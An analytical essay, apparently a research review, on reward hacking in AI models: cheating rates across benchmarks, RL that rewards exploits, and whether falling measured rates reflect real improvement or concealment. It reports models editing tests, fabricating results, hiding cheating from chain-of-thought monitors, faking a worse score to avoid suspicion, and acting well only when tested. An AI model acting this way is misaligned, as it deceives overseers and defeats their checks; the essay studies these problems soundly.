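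Capability predicted hacking poorly on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but on the standard tasks Opus 4.5 never hacked, while o3 hacked in 11.8 percent of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and hacking comes to only about 0.26.

Thaman found that, within each company's range, models trained with more emphasis on RL and reasoning hacked more than "production-aligned" ones, in which RL was one part of broader training for safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's models fit this description well, with hacking rates of 0.9 percent for GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3. The Anthropic comparison is weaker because both models are reasoning models, although Thaman classes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as production-aligned and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as closer to a reasoning model. The fall from 3.9 percent for Claude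 3.7 Sonnet to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore reflect better training environments or better alignment training instead of less RL.

Models with visible reasoning stated a rationale for 72 percent of their hacks. This figure doesn't measure how many hacks were knowing exploits, because a model can explain an action without recognising it as unintended. One agent opened the metadata because it seemed "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs", which a sensible employee might also think. Another noticed that the checker only required certain numbers to be present, and decided to make up plausible ones. The second rationale is much stronger evidence that the model knew it wasn't doing what the task called for.

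### When training rewards cheating

RL does not always increase hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained two models to have a particular character, one using assigned rules and the other using rules grounded in values. They then gave each model either ordinary RL on coding tasks or RL on tasks they had deliberately made hackable. On the impossible contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*, the model with assigned rules hacked 0.5 percent of the time after ordinary RL and 52 percent after hackable RL, while the model with values-based rules hacked 6.4 and 13 percent of the time. On the impossible software repairs, ordinary RL reduced both models' hacking below its level before RL.

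The hackable training also made the models worse at the software repairs when the faulty tests were corrected, so a model can learn to cheat without becoming more capable. The experiment covers one training recipe and two unusual models, but it suggests that the increases in the four before-and-after pairs depended on what RL rewarded.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a related experiment in which three Qwen models received identical training in an environment with an exploitable reward and were then tested on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Hacking rose in all three models. It went from 4 percent before training to 41 percent after RL in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding specialist, and reached 17 percent in Qwen3-8B.

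The researchers concluded that larger models and coding specialists were more vulnerable. The evidence about size is weak because the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the largest hacked less than half as often as the coding specialist.

Hacking can also grow within a single training run. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team trained an agent to repair real software. The team had removed the best-known ways to find the official fix, including the links from each project to its online copy. In the later stages of RL, the agent found other ways, such as restoring the link to GitHub or downloading the project's history again.

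The team blocked any command that contained both a link to a software project and a network tool such as git or curl, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It couldn't cut off the internet entirely because agents need it to read documentation and install software. After improving the block, the researchers read transcripts and found that the improved version had effectively eliminated the hacking.

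The published training curves show the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified during RL, with and without the block. Cao and colleagues write that, without the block, the agent learned to retrieve answers "as model capability increases". Rogero uses the same curves as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. Both explanations fit the curves, because the agent was gaining skill and being rewarded for retrieved answers over the same training steps. The curves show benchmark scores, so they do not give a hacking rate to compare with capability.

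With the block in place, the agent still learned to work on longer tasks, and its average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. Capability could therefore grow without successful hacking, although the agent may still have been inclined to hack. The model was also fairly small, using 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, and its developers acknowledged that it trailed Claude Opus 4.5 on complex software tasks. An agent evidently doesn't need to be among the most capable to learn this kind of exploit.

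A case from the AI company Poolside separates hacking from capability more clearly. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that their model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 percent to about 64 percent over one weekend of RL. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The agent had learned to search each project's history for the official fix, so its hacking had increased much faster than its general ability.

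### Harder tasks

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from testing the same model on easier and harder versions of a task. Thaman made a hard variant of each step with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, decoys and extra hidden checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The hacking rates of six of the 13 models were:

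| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own, but if difficulty made no difference, the chance of all 13 rates rising would be about 1 in 8,000. Each model's capability and training were the same in both conditions, so something about the hard variants must have caused the rise. It could be the lower chance of honest success, but tighter time limits may also encourage shortcuts, and longer runs give an agent more opportunities to take one.

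Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each task depended on the results of the one before. Hacking rose sharply when chains reached five tasks, the first length at which agents had to produce something they couldn't check themselves. Longer chains also give more opportunities to hack, but a constant probability of hacking at each step would have produced a gradual rise.

METR found cheating on much longer tasks in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on tests of public models and of the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR describes its figure as a minimum for runs that appeared to succeed on its longest tasks.

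*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to an estimation task. The agent then widened its stated range of uncertainty so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight", which is strong evidence that it recognised it should not have used the answer.

The tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts came from an early version of MirrorCode, according to Rogero. In this benchmark, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and some tasks would take a person weeks. Opus 4.6 tried to steal the grading rubric from the testing software in various elaborate ways. The tasks were extremely hard, but flaws in the early version may also have raised the rate.

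The 16 percent figure is also limited because it is a share of successes rather than of all runs. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 2 percent of runs, whatever the task length. If it also succeeds honestly in 78 percent of runs on short tasks, cheating accounts for 2.5 percent of its successes (2 out of 80). If it succeeds honestly in only 10 percent of runs on long tasks, that share rises to 17 percent (2 out of 12), although the model cheats no more often. METR's figure therefore shows that many apparent successes on long tasks are not genuine, but it does not show that longer tasks make models cheat more.

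METR's report cannot show whether more capable models cheated more, either. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

### A false improvement on a fixed benchmark

If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, using the same benchmark for every generation creates a problem. Consider an invented benchmark of 100 programming tasks. An older model solves 40 of them honestly and hacks half of the 60 it can't solve. Its successor solves 80 honestly and also hacks half of the rest. A third column shows what happens if the tester gives the successor a harder set of tasks:

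| | Older model | Newer model, same tasks | Newer model, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it solves honestly | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Tasks it cannot solve | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Hacks | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Overall hacking rate | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Hacking rate on tasks it cannot solve | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the original tasks, the newer model's hacking rate is two thirds lower than the older model's, but it is just as likely to hack when it can't solve a task. The improvement disappears on tasks that are as hard for the newer model as the original tasks were for the older one. Even if the newer model hacked 80 percent of the original tasks it couldn't solve, its overall rate would be only 16 percent, so hacking would still seem to have fallen by almost half.

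In general, if *s* is the share of tasks that a model can solve honestly, *r* its hacking rate on those tasks and *q* its hacking rate on the others, the overall rate is

$$h = s\,r + (1-s)\,q.$$

The example assumes that *r* is zero, but as long as *r* is smaller than *q*, an increase in *s* lowers *h* even if the model's inclinations don't change. This may explain some of the declines on fixed benchmarks. In *EvilGenie*, models that solved more problems tended to hack less, and *SpecBench* attributes stronger models' smaller gaps partly to their better understanding of what the specification requires.

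Real models also cheat on tasks they could solve without cheating. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 apparently could have solved most of the tasks for which it looked up the answer. To measure *r* and *q* separately, a tester could run a model with the exploits closed off to see which tasks it solves, then run it again with the exploits available.

On the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, *s* is zero for every model, so the overall rate equals *q*. Changes in *s* therefore can't explain the rise among OpenAI's models or the fall among Claude models. However, the models also differed in their training.

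### What a clean test of claim 3 would hold fixed

A clean test would start with models of several sizes from one family, with the same pretraining data and no earlier RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two older models to avoid earlier RL, which could have interacted with the hacking being studied or hidden it.

Every model would then go through the same RL, in environments with the same exploitable flaws, and the same alignment training. Small differences in method can matter. *SimHack* (2026) describes experiments that changed one factor at a time, including model size, the number of attempts, the learning rate and the order of the prompts, and tracked when detectable hacking began. A researcher who changed several of these together could mistake the effect of one for the effect of size. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times at each size, because a model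 may find an exploit early by luck and then earn reward for it throughout the run.

Even with identical training, a larger model would solve more of the tasks honestly, so it might earn less of its reward from hacks. Researchers could run the experiment once with the same tasks for all models, and once with tasks chosen so that each model could honestly solve about half. Results from the first version would include the effect of growing competence. The second would show how hacking changes when the work gets harder as models improve, which is closer to how people use them.

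In the final tests, the models would need the same harness, effort setting, detector and prompts. The prompts matter because METR (2026) believes they can influence the cheating it observes. Some exploits should be easy enough for the smallest model to carry out, and the researchers should count failed attempts. Otherwise, they might mistake greater skill at hacking for greater willingness to hack. They should also report hacking separately for tasks that a model can solve honestly and tasks that it can't.

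All of this would test only the looser version of claim 3. To test the claim as stated, the researchers would also have to vary the risk of detection, which Pan and colleagues did not do in their 2022 experiments on network size.

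## Deciding whether a lower rate means less hacking

By late 2026, measured hacking rates were very low for several of the newest models. These models may have hacked less, or they may have hidden it better. Ngo expected misbehaviour to go from crude to subtle (claim 4), and he and Cotra both expected penalties to teach models some concealment (claim 5). Either change would lower the measured rate even if models hacked just as often.

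A low rate can also come from a model that recognises tests and behaves well only there. The three explanations lead to different predictions about other measurements:

| Explanation | Cheating in tests, measured without a monitor | Cheating in real use | If the model believes nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hacks less | Falls | Falls | No change |
| It hides its hacks | Does not fall | Does not fall | Hacks may become more open |
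| It behaves well only in tests | Falls | Does not fall | More hacking |

Hidden tests are one way to measure cheating without a monitor. More than one explanation for a lower rate can be true of the same model, and claim 5 allows for some real improvement.

### Penalising flagged reasoning

The most direct evidence on claim 5 comes from an experiment by Baker and colleagues. They trained a reasoning agent, less advanced than OpenAI's leading models, to repair small codebases so that all the unit tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. This kind of cheating was easy to measure. When the agent's code passed, the researchers restored the original tests and reran them, and they counted code that now failed as cheating.

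When reward came only from passing the tests, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It was open enough about this that, by halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost all of the cheating.

The researchers then changed the reward so that an agent earned it only if its code passed and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning. The agent trained this way wrote more honest solutions and cheated less than the other agent. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Anyone who relied on the monitor would have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared.

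The penalty's effect depended on the amount of training. Early on, the penalised agent was more capable than the unpenalised one and cheated no more. The researchers also used the monitor to screen finished answers, rejecting flagged ones until one passed or 32 had failed. From about a quarter of the way through training, the rate at which the penalised agent's cheating answers passed this screen rose quickly, while the unpenalised agent's rate stayed low. The researchers could see this only because they had a separate measure of cheating, which most real training lacks.

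The result supports claim 5, including the qualifier "partly", because the penalty both reduced cheating and hid it. Cotra and Ngo described a model that anticipates discovery, but selection alone could have produced this result, so it doesn't show that the agent wanted to hide anything. Some cheating attempts presumably came with reasoning that didn't mention cheating, and training rewarded those but not the other cheating attempts.

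The experiment also may not describe current models. The cheating was very simple, and a monitor that saw the agent's actions would probably have caught much more of it. Baker and colleagues think models may find complex exploits harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly, though they expect this difficulty to lessen as models improve. According to METR, OpenAI has also refrained from training its models against their chains of thought.

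Even then, training can still favor exploits that the monitor misses, though less strongly. OpenAI used its monitor to decide which flaws in its training environments to fix, so an exploit that the monitor missed could keep earning reward. Baker and colleagues found no evidence that this was making their models' reasoning less informative.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might hide nothing and still behave well only because it thinks good behaviour earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers at Apollo Research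 and OpenAI made models believe that the grader and the developer disagreed.

The disagreement could have gone in the prompt, but models tend to recognise such prompts as tests. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't simply imitate them. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses a style that its documents say the grader prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the gap is

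$$R_1 - R_2.$$

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. For the main comparisons of coding style, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The growth was clear in some tests and doubtful in others.

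The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it thought the grader would reward honesty (right-hand column), but broke it far more often when it thought the grader would reward a finished task (left-hand column). A developer who saw only the right-hand column would think that training had made the model more honest. A second test, about falsifying records, showed a similar pattern.

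Højmark and colleagues question whether good behaviour in tests reflects alignment. If a model seeks reward, training against its misbehaviour may only change what it believes earns reward in that setting, and the improvement may disappear where nobody is grading. Cotra similarly argued in 2022 that Alex, her hypothetical model, would learn to avoid only the bad acts that people might discover.

The method passed some useful checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its tests. On one style choice, the trained version had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the hacking version's gap was only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original, which matched Redwood's impression that this version had learned hacking less thoroughly.

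But all the evidence about change during training comes from one run. The documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Above all, the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show that the released o3, or any later model, behaves well only for the grader's approval.

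### When models think about the test

OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* examined how the same training affected o3's reasoning. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fill in a safety log is metagaming if it reasons about how a program will score its entries.

Metagaming increased during capability training, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. The share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed. The model also began to use words such as "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it, which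 the researchers noticed only after a lot of reading by hand.

In the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent at the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI wrote that the model might have learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grader, and that the company was still working on a way to tell the difference.

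Other tests are evidence against a general habit of silence, because such a habit should have reduced metagaming in all of them. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. The later training apparently changed the model's behavior in some situations but not in others.

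Evaluation awareness can distort a hacking rate even if a model hides nothing. Suppose a model hacks in 10 percent of runs when it thinks the work is real and in 1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 40 percent of runs, testers will measure a rate of 6.4 percent. If its successor hacks at the same two rates but suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, they will measure 1.9 percent. Hacking will seem to have fallen by 70 percent, but users will still see a rate of 10 percent.

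Tests can also overstate hacking, because a model that cheats mainly when it expects a grade would hack more in tests than in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for an answer key after working out which benchmark it was facing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they were thinking about a scorer. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Correcting a model's published rate for evaluation awareness requires knowing whether it makes that model hack more or less.

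Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem. Apollo found such remarks in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may have suspected a test less often, or only written about its suspicions less often. OpenAI warned of the second possibility in its system card, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR had seen Sol reason about its evaluation, so the model hadn't stopped thinking about tests.

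OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains two measurements that help a little. On average, a monitor could infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning about equally well for Sol and GPT-5.5. The card also measures how well a model can control its reasoning when told to, for instance by writing only in lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, Sol managed this in 1.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Sol's rate is higher, but still so low that it probably can't reliably disguise its reasoning on purpose. The agent that Baker and colleagues penalised didn't need this skill, however, because training had shaped its reasoning directly.

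### Why a fall could worry METR

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra's low rates are the kind of drop METR described.

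A low detected rate of cheating can be evidence of both real improvement and concealment. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next model will cheat as openly as the last one, a 30 percent chance that it will cheat less, and a 10 percent chance that it will hide its cheating. A detected rate near zero rules out open cheating and leaves the other two possibilities in the same proportion, so the chance of real improvement rises from 30 to 75 percent and the chance of concealment from 10 to 25 percent. The observer should worry more about concealment than before but still think improvement is three times as likely.

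The example also shows why a low rate isn't enough to decide between the two explanations. A low rate is equally likely under both, so their relative probability depends on what the observer already believed about the model and its training.

Individual cases give some support to claim 4. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The submission was subtle, but Anthropic could read the model's stated reason. Cases like this show that some models disguise their results, but not how often, because people hear only about the attempts that someone noticed.

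### The case for real improvement

Developers can reduce hacking without rewarding concealment, for example by fixing training environments so that cheating earns no reward. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this by blocking access to official solutions. Rogero writes that sources generally agree that such fixes reduce reward hacking. They put no pressure on a model's reasoning, but they work only for flaws that developers know about.

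Developers can also change what a model learns from the hacks that remain. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience, and developers can still see which environments have flaws. Rogero reports better results from this than from ordinary human feedback. But researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works, and they have found gaps in it. Developers use it mainly to stop hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, so it may not lower the hacking rate.

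Commercial incentives also favour real improvement, at least where customers can see the result. If a coding agent reports success but delivers broken code, the programmer using it will eventually notice, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning. Concealing hacks would help a developer's published test scores more than it would help these customers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has some evidence of this kind. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol write a new final reply to each. Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same simulation. The conversations came from real users, so they gave Sol fewer signs that it was being tested.

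Sol did worse in a similar simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, more often taking actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. Transformer puts the rate at about one in 400 tasks. OpenAI's classifier relied on the model's chain of thought, so concealment could have affected both results. But a model that had learned to hide misconduct in general would be unlikely to look better in chat and worse in coding. These mixed results are easier to explain if training improved some behaviors and worsened others.

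Some evidence also suggests that models can cheat on graded tasks without a wider plan. OpenAI's metagaming study looked for signs that the late o3 checkpoint had adopted a malicious character and found none, even though the checkpoint often took misaligned actions. The researchers also ran some of the tests that had revealed broader misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 reward hacking experiment, and found no misaligned conduct or reasoning. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any general drive to please graders. If most hacking consists of such tricks, a developer can train them away one by one, and the model has no larger aim to protect by hiding them.

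A weakness of this argument is that the rate of successful hacking in that part of o3's training was very low, whereas Anthropic's models had learned to hack much more thoroughly. OpenAI's result therefore provides little evidence about models that hack often. It is also somewhat at odds with the 78-point difference in promise-breaking, which suggests that o3 had learned something more general than a collection of tricks from reinforcement learning.

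### Checks that could refute concealment

The general claim that models are hiding their hacks can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a model hid them from the latest test too. A more specific claim can be tested, such as the claim that GPT-6 Astra still looks up leaked answers but no longer writes about it. If that is true, its score should drop when testers block access to the answers. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong, at least for those answers.

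Sealed harnesses are useful here because the results don't depend on reading what the model writes. Cursor's sealed-harness comparison included no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5, so running it on the models with very low rates would be an obvious next step. The comparison would still miss exploits the testers hadn't thought to block.

Testers can also build new tests after a model's training has ended. OpenAI's metagaming study notes that developers build evaluations from misbehaviour they catch in real use, then work to improve their models' scores on them. A good score on such an evaluation may show only that the model has learned what people check for. A new test with a different kind of temptation would show whether the improvement carries over, but a capable model may still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test.

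Transcripts of real work largely avoid that problem. In Transluce's August 2026 study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 judged each coding session against detailed written criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every verdict of severe misconduct. In SWE-chat, the public part of the data, 1.9 percent of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, meaning the agent weakened a check on its work without permission. Severe overselling, meaning false or misleading claims of success, appeared in 1.8 percent.

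These rates show that misconduct happens outside tests, but they can't yet show whether it is declining. Users gave different models different work, and Transluce warns that comparisons between models are unreliable. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose sessions had unusually explicit review rules. The judges also had trouble detecting lies by omission, which are the kind of lie one would expect from a model that had become more subtle.

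A better comparison would give old and new models the same real tasks, as OpenAI tries to do in its simulations. Researchers would need about 2,800 independent sessions with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1.9 to 1 percent. They would also need to include difficult tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that misbehaviour is more common and more visible when agents work alone on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, so a sample of routine requests could make any model look good.

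Tools that read a model's internal activity could reveal what it leaves out of its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe results from two of Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them. This distinction grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

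A chain of thought that doesn't mention the grader is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't thinking about it. But a model may know its work will be graded and still do it honestly. A more informative experiment would suppress that awareness in a model with a very low hacking rate, then measure its hacking without relying on its reasoning. If the rate rose sharply, and the intervention hadn't damaged the model in other ways, that would be strong evidence that the model had behaved well only because it expected to be checked. If the rate stayed low, that explanation would be much harder to defend.

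Even a model that passed might have motives that these checks don't target. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model motivated purely by reward would probably be noticeable at first, but that training could just as plausibly produce related motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. A model that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to behave well in any test it thought might affect its release.

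Most outsiders can't run the experiments on internal activity, because the leading developers don't release their models' weights. METR similarly wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol's successors that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitoring system, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
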